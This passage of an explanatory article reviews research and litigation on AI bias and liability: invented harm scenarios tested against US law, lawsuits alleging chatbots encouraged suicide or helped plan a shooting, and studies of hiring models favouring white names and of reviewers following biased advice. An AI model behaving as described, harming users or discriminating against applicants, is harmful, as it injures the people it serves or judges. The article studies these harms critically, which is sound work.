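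They also explain why general-purpose models are harder to evaluate. A test of a lending model has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and other evaluators can reproduce it. For general-purpose models, evaluators resort to testing broad abilities such as reasoning, and a good score is weak evidence of how the model will perform on any real task.

If regulators took this advice, they would need company logs less in some areas. A bank knows when it uses GPT-4 to assess loans, and its regulator can ask. Logs matter most for private use, where people use the model directly rather than through a regulated organisation. But regulating only how models are used, like auditing only deployers, would not correct a bias in the model itself.

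### Five invented cases and seven kinds of law

In *Safeguarding human values* (2024), the legal scholar Inyoung Cheong, Caliskan and the computer security researcher Tadayoshi Kohno asked whether existing American law would compensate people harmed by AI. They held a workshop for ten experts in security, machine learning, language processing and law, in which Cheong and Kohno themselves took part. The experts listed possible uses of AI, the people each would affect, the data involved and the likely good and bad results. Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno then wrote five scenarios and worked out how a court might treat each one. Three outside legal experts commented on the analysis.

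In the first scenario, only rich school districts can afford an AI tutor, and their pupils pull far ahead. In the second, a free tutoring app called SecretEdu turns students against LGBTQIA+ people. In the third, online communities train a writing tool on their own posts, and it produces abuse aimed at particular people. In the fourth, a user self-harms after becoming obsessed with an AI replica of a former partner. In the fifth, a more advanced version of that service lets the user have sexual interactions with the replica without the former partner's knowledge.

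The study rates whether each of seven kinds of law could hold the AI company accountable. It rates the US Constitution and civil rights laws "Unlikely" in every scenario. The other five kinds each get a "Maybe" in at least one:

| Scenario | Laws rated "Maybe" |
|---|---|
| Unequal tutoring | None |
| SecretEdu | Product liability |
| Abusive writing tool | Defamation; privacy laws |
| Replica and self-harm | Product liability; privacy laws; intentional infliction of emotional distress |
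| Sexual replica | Deepfake laws; privacy laws; intentional infliction of emotional distress |

Of the 35 ratings, 26 are "Unlikely" and the other nine are "Maybe". The ratings are the authors' legal judgement about imagined events, and other lawyers might disagree. According to the project's web page for *Is the U.S. Legal System Ready for AI's Challenges to Human Values?* (Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno, 2023), the first two drafts cited two publications that did not exist. The authors removed these citations within a week of posting the first draft.

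### The SecretEdu case

SecretEdu teaches well, and almost every student in town uses it. It never openly defames any individual, but it fosters distrust of LGBTQIA+ people. Some students attack participants in a parade and go to prison. Advocacy groups then sue the company.

A constitutional claim fails because the guarantee of equal protection binds only governments, and SecretEdu is private. Civil rights laws cover some private businesses, but Cheong and colleagues doubt that an app counts as an educational programme or as a "public accommodation", a category made up mainly of physical places. Using publicly funded training data would not bring the company under these laws unless it received public money directly. Defamation law protects individuals and very small groups (fewer than 25 people, according to one case), not a whole community.

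Product liability is more promising because someone suffered a physical injury. The paper cites lawsuits over Snapchat's "Speed Filter", which displayed a user's speed on photos and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously. One court allowed a claim that the filter's design was defective, and a later ruling held that Snapchat could have foreseen the danger.

The victims would still have to prove that SecretEdu's bias caused the attacks, even though students chose to commit them. Suppose a town usually has four such attacks a year and has seven in the year after the app arrives. If the app caused the extra three, it caused 43 percent of the attacks. A plaintiff in a civil case must normally show that the product more likely than not caused her own injury. On these numbers alone, none of the seven victims could do so, even though the app harmed three of them. They also could not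 easily compare students who used the app with those who did not, since almost everyone used it.

The "Maybe" depends on the violence, because product liability, as the study describes it, covers physical injury. A student who grows up among classmates taught to distrust her, but is not physically injured, has no claim. This is close to the representational harm that Caliskan has studied since 2016, and the laws in the study offer almost no protection against it.

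Another difficulty is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide. Cheong and colleagues think it should not protect generative AI, because a chatbot composes its answers rather than just displaying other people's posts. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said the same about ChatGPT. But a chatbot's output also draws on other people's text and the user's prompt, and courts have applied Section 230 broadly, including to Google's automated search suggestions. Cheong and colleagues therefore treat the law mainly as a source of uncertainty. They expected courts to take years to settle the question, and warned that the uncertainty could deter victims from suing in the meantime.

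### New rights, safety rules and liability

Cheong and colleagues propose creating new legal rights, such as a right to fair access to important AI tools, and reconsidering the doctrine that constitutional rights bind only the government. They also call for safety regulation, including third-party audits of training data, impact assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, with grants and shared tools for smaller developers.

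The third change is to liability. They suggest strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the company was at fault, and point to a proposed European Union directive, since withdrawn, that would have let courts presume a causal link unless the company disproved it. Strict liability would add little for SecretEdu's victims, who could probably prove fault because the authors assume that the company acted with bad intent. A presumption of causation would help them much more.

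The authors also draw on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice neutral on its face can be unlawful if it produces unequal results for a protected group, even if no one intended to discriminate. They would let a company defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. This defense would reward careful testing, but it would also bring back much of the argument over fault that strict liability is meant to avoid.

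Critics of early regulation warn that it could stifle innovation and let large companies shape the rules in their favour. The authors take this concern seriously and note some advantages of the American preference for narrow laws, which legislators can fit to each industry and pass more easily. They argue, however, that waiting for court cases leaves the burden on injured people, who know least about how the system works. The grants for smaller developers address part of the critics' concern, but the authors do not estimate what compliance would cost.

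Free speech is the harder objection. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down limits on indecent material online because they were vague and too broad. Cheong and colleagues reply that denying Section 230 protection to AI companies would hardly affect users' speech, since a company can suppress a chatbot's answer without deleting the original post it learned from. This argument works for Section 230, but it does not answer the free speech objection to a law against SecretEdu, because the app mostly conveys a hostile attitude and American courts protect hostile opinions even when people voice them openly. Audits and impact assessments are easier to defend because they forbid no opinion.

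### Chatbots in court, 2025 and 2026

Plaintiffs have since tested several of the study's doubts in court. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Conway allowed product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling supports the "Maybe" that Cheong and colleagues gave to the replica and self-harm case. It helps SecretEdu's victims less, because the fault in SecretEdu lies in the ideas it expressed.

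*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots and that Character.AI has settled. The rulings so far agree with the study's view of Section 230, and they came sooner than it predicted. The settlement is weaker evidence because it sets no precedent and does not establish that a chatbot caused an injury. More than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI alone by June 2026. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News) describes one in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

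The closest parallel to SecretEdu is the litigation over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which raises the disputes over causation, foreseeability and speech that the study predicted. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow, who says that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, responded that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

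In one respect, the real plaintiffs are in a better position than SecretEdu's victims would be. They allege that a particular man planned a particular crime with a chatbot, and a record of his conversations could help show what the chatbot contributed. SecretEdu's victims would have to trace a gradual change of attitude across a whole town. The company logs that Caliskan wants summarised for regulators can therefore also be used in court as evidence about individual users.

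On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general also wants a new law that would provide for heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors when a company's chatbot plays a role in a crime, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The proposal suggests that he, like Cheong and colleagues, does not want to rely on existing law alone.

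Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. This approach focuses more on what OpenAI told the public and less on what caused any one injury, so it may avoid part of the problem encountered in the study. The states' examples are mostly of physical harm or things that can lead to it, such as encouraging suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. They also complain about poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data. Bernard and Hendrix mention no claim about stereotypes or discrimination, so the suits they describe don't test the study's bleakest ratings.

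## Audits and human oversight of AI hiring tools, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, Caliskan's policy work focused on hiring, where employers already use AI to sort applicants and the law forbids discrimination. With Kyra Wilson, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, she tested whether language models rank the same résumé differently under different names. They then studied whether people correct a model's bias when they make the final choice. In two 2025 Brookings articles, they called for outside audits of hiring tools, including those that only advise a human.

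### The same résumé under 80 names

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) treated résumé screening as a search problem, with the job description as the query and the résumés as the documents to rank. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including accountants, engineers and secondary school teachers. They put one of 80 names at the top of each résumé, with 20 names each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans.

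Three models then produced an embedding of each whole document. Wilson and Caliskan ranked the résumés by their cosine similarity to each job description and selected the top 10 percent. For an occupation with 20 résumés, they selected 160 of the 1,600 named versions. If names made no difference, every group would have about the same share of the selected résumés. They used a chi-square test to check whether one group had more selected résumés than chance would explain. With three models and nine occupations, each comparison required 27 tests.

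| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first | Tests favouring the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

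These are percentages of tests, not of applicants. Among 1,000 selected résumés, a split of 535 to 465 would be a significant preference, so a model can favour men in a test and still select many women. The 0 percent for Black men means that no test favoured them over white men, not that the models selected none of them. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, the first Brookings article (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), is easy to misread on this point because it gives the figure as how often the models "selected" Black men's names.

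The race figures also do not fit 27 tests. Twenty-three out of 27 is 85.2 percent, close to the printed figure, but no whole number of tests out of 27 gives 8.6 or 6.3 percent. Using three selection cut-offs instead of one would give 81 tests, and all three figures are close to 69, 7 and 5 out of 81, but the paper does not mention 81 tests. With either total, the models favoured white names in most tests.

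The result for Black men is an example of the intersectional bias that Caliskan wants audits to cover, since a test of gender alone would have shown men ahead of women.

In their first test on race, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in web text as the Black men's names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent. The first result may therefore reflect how common the names were as much as race.

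The population-based names are closer to what an employer would see, and an applicant loses the job whatever the cause. But because of the reversal, the study cannot show that language models generally prefer white applicants. The Brookings article describes the choice of names in an appendix but leaves out the reversal, which is a serious omission in an article for policymakers. The reversal also strengthens the case for testing each system, since a detail irrelevant to the job changed which group the models favoured.

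### Reviewers and biased recommendations

Employers often answer concerns about AI hiring tools by pointing out that a person makes the decision. In a survey cited in a University of Washington (2025) news release, 80 percent of organisations using these tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard on 528 people recruited online. Each participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to hide the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants.

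Participants first chose candidates without AI. They then saw three sets of recommendations in random order: one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased, which recommended candidates of only one race. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves to control the bias, and based the moderate level on real models' résumé rankings.

For high-status jobs such as computer systems analyst, participants chose mostly white candidates 49.3 percent of the time without AI. When the AI recommended only white candidates, the figure rose to 90.4 percent. When it recommended only non-white candidates, participants chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7 percent of the time. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

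These numbers look larger than the effect on applicants because of the study's design. Anyone who chose three people and avoided the unqualified one had to take two from one group and one from the other. If 90.4 percent of participants choose two white men and the rest choose one, white men receive about 63 percent of the interviews, up from about 50 percent without AI. This is still a large shift for equally qualified candidates.

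The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the other candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following its advice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a recruiter would pass over a clearly better applicant because a model advised it. The participants were also not hiring professionals, and professionals who use one tool for months might notice a pattern that people would miss in four decisions.

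Interviews with recruiters give some reason to doubt that experience solves the problem. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they kept the final say, but AI helped define the job, write the interview criteria and summarise the candidates' answers, so it had already shaped much of the information behind their choices. Many felt they had to use AI because of pressure from managers or the large number of AI-written applications. These are self-reports from a small sample, and they do not measure bias.

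To see whether bias could be reduced, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an Implicit Association Test, the psychology test that Caliskan had adapted for the WEAT, before screening résumés. Their choices followed racial stereotypes about job status about 13 percent less closely. The university described this as a drop in bias in its release, but none of the paper's pairwise comparisons was statistically significant, so employers have little reason yet to rely on such training.

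The team, joined by Soham Chatterjee, continued this work in *Resume Screening, Fast and Slow*, a paper on how biased recommendations influence human decisions. Caliskan lists it as a paper for the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

### Advice and autonomy

The second Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), presents the experiment as evidence of harm to reviewers as well as applicants. The harm to reviewers is a loss of autonomy, meaning the ability to act on one's own values and reasons. Wilson and Caliskan assume that reviewers followed their own values when they chose without AI. Biased recommendations then changed their choices without their knowing that race lay behind the advice.

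People often follow advice without losing their autonomy. A manager who asks a colleague to break a tie between two good candidates still makes the decision. The participants in the experiment faced such a tie, and a near-even split between white and non-white candidates does not show that each had a firm view for the AI to override.

The argument is better if it rests on what the reviewers would reject. A reviewer who believes that race should not affect hiring but unknowingly passes on a racial preference is acting against her own values, even if she had no favourite among the candidates. The experiment offers some support for this. Among participants who rated the AI's advice as unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by 4 percentage points on average when it matched common stereotypes, and by 49.3 points when it ran against them. They seem to have resisted the bias they could recognise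 but missed the one they did not expect.

The concern for autonomy can also conflict with the concern for equality. Wilson points out in the university's release that people are more likely to make unbiased decisions if developers tune the models well. Applicants would then get better results, but reviewers would be no more independent, because they would still be deferring to the system. In the November article, she and Caliskan write that intentional "corrective bias" can support a fairer allocation of resources. But a hidden corrective preference would bypass a reviewer's judgement as much as a harmful one, and American law forbids employers to choose by race. Wilson and Caliskan do not say in the article how to settle this conflict.

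In the University of Washington release, Caliskan says, "I don’t want to place all the responsibility on people using AI." She adds that scientists must reduce bias in their systems and that policy is needed too. Her 2017 answer was less specific: she said that responsibility lay with "all of us".

### Audits, access and appeals

In the April article, Wilson and Caliskan apply the 2016 preprint's point about proxies to résumés. They write that word choice, addresses and education still reveal who someone is after the names are deleted. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool marked down graduates of all-women's colleges, and a college is too relevant to a job application to remove. If résumés can't be completely stripped of such clues, the tools' results have to be tested, as Caliskan has argued since 2021.

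They want legislators to require regular audits or reports, with public results. They also want independent auditors to have access to proprietary systems and standard test materials. Access was a problem in their own research, and Caliskan says in the 2025 release that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible". They cite the British data protection regulator as a model of what access can achieve. It audited AI recruitment software and issued nearly 300 recommendations that providers then used.

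The most distinctive demand Caliskan and her co-authors make is that audit laws should also cover tools that work alongside a human. They criticise New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, because it lets firms avoid disclosure if people share in the decision, and lets the firms judge for themselves whether they qualify. In April 2025 they based this demand on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. The experiment published that autumn gave the demand much stronger support. If reviewers usually follow the AI, exempting the tools they use would leave much of the discrimination unaudited.

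Wilson and Caliskan also want employers to tell applicants when they use AI, get their consent and let them appeal. Their model is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires American employers to tell applicants when a background check or credit report led to a rejection. Applicants can then dispute errors, and the reporting agency must investigate.

The comparison works well for notice but less well for appeals. An applicant can dispute a factual error in a credit report, such as a debt they have already paid, but a similarity score of 0.71 gives them no such error to point out. An appeal would therefore require a person to reassess the application, and the experiment suggests that this person should not see the AI's recommendation first.

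### A real hiring tool

Neither experiment observed real hiring. The résumé study used general-purpose embedding models from 2023 and 2024, truncated long résumés and did not examine any later stage of selection. A much larger study of a product already in use appeared in May 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes 4 million applications to 150 employers, all assessed by one vendor's tool.

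The Stanford researchers used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law that flags a hiring process if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the most-selected group's rate. They found that 26 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool failed this test for their group. If selection rates had been equal, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

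The study confirms that a commercial tool can produce racial disparities on a large scale, and that researchers need real data to find them. The tool scores short games, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), so the study does not show that language models misjudge résumés.

It also shows that an audit can miss such disparities, because the researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled all the positions. In a hypothetical example, 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. The tool recommends 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the warehouse job, but 20 Black and 40 white applicants for the finance job. It recommends 80 people from each group overall, which looks fair, even though Black applicants were half as likely as white applicants to be recommended for the finance job.

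According to the researchers, official guidance for New York City's law appears to call for pooling data in this way, Fortune (2026) reports. Ending the exemption for human decision-makers would therefore not be enough. The standard evaluation procedures Caliskan calls for would also need to require auditors to examine each position separately.

Auditing employers one at a time would miss another harm. People who applied to several positions were more likely to be rejected from all of them than if the employers had decided independently. If four employers each reject half their applicants independently, one person in 16 is rejected by all four. If all four follow the same score, one in two could be. Only an auditor with the vendor's data from several employers could detect this pattern.

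### Unintended discrimination and the cost of rules

In the November article, Wilson and Caliskan ask legislators to cover disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. The models in the résumé study favored white names without being instructed to, so a law that required proof of intent would rarely apply to an employer who used them. Texas passed a law requiring proof of intent in 2025. Colorado's 2024 act also covers unintended discrimination, but in November 2025 it had not yet taken effect and legislators were still debating liability for disparate impact.

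Federal enforcement was weakening too. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, removed its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025 and later halted its disparate-impact investigations. Wilson and Caliskan want the agency to resume those investigations, and they write that courts should rule for the plaintiff if an employer cannot explain how its system reached a decision. This goes further than the usual legal test, which lets an employer defend a practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. An employer might prove this by showing that high scorers perform better at work, even if it cannot explain any single score.

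Applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant sued the maker of the screening software rather than the employers. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the company could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 provisionally allowed age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action. If the agency argument succeeds, developers will be open to liability as well as deployers, the group Caliskan and Steed focused on in 2022.

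The main objection to new duties is their cost. Virginia's legislature passed a bill against AI discrimination in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, saying it would burden smaller firms that deploy AI and threaten innovation. Wilson and Caliskan argue that regulation can steer innovation instead of stifling it. They propose tax incentives for responsible development, closer cooperation between industry and universities, and computer science courses that teach ethics. They also want a larger share of AI funding to go to better evaluation methods.

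This answers the objection about innovation better than the one about small firms. A tax break for developers does not pay for an audit at a company with 12 employees. But exempting small firms would leave out employers Caliskan worries about. In the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024), she says that small companies could try to use these systems to hire more efficiently, but "it comes with great risks".

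Auditing the vendor once on behalf of all its customers could reduce the cost, since the vendor already holds the scores for every position. Results for small employers would still be statistically unreliable. If ten people from each of two groups apply and the tool recommends four from the first and three from the second, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Recommending one more person from the second group would have made the rates equal.

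### Reporting the uncertainty

Caliskan's most recent work on audits addresses this kind of uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026), on which she is senior author, draws on risk science, the study of how to assess and communicate risk in fields such as nuclear power. Of the 21 measures of hiring fairness it reviews, 20 describe how severe a disparity is but not how likely. Of 28 evaluations that used these measures, 21 reported a single figure with no indication of how much it might vary.

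They then reanalysed the 2024 résumé data for one model, GritLM, comparing white and Black men. For each set of candidates, they selected the top 50 and divided the lower of the two groups' selection rates by the higher. The average ratio was 0.763, equivalent to about 28 men from one group and 22 from the other, but ratios for individual sets ranged from 0.042 to 1. About 55 percent of the sets failed the four-fifths rule. With a threshold of 0.666, which the researchers based on statistical significance, only 21 percent failed.

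This gives a better idea of the size of the bias than saying that white men came out ahead in every test. However, the measure always divides the lower rate by the higher one, so some of the failures could be cases in which the model favoured Black men.

Wilson and colleagues rate their knowledge as weak because the simulation simplifies real hiring and experts disagree about what counts as harm. They recommend that evaluators report severity, variability and the strength of the evidence together, and propose an AI Risk Report Card that does so in plain language. In their sample card, they rate GritLM's résumé screening as "very high risk", based on moderate harm and high uncertainty. They have not yet tested whether the card helps people make better decisions.

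The overall rating could mislead an employer who reads nothing else on the card, since part of it reflects what the researchers do not know. Treating discrimination as a risk is also dangerous because employers may mistake risk management for fairness, as King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026) reports from a study of how 41 people in technology and recruitment talked about AI. An employer could use a report card to estimate its chance of a lawsuit and keep the tool if the chance seemed small. A regulator could prevent that by setting the threshold at which a firm must correct or withdraw a tool, but the GritLM results show that the outcome depends heavily on the threshold it picks.
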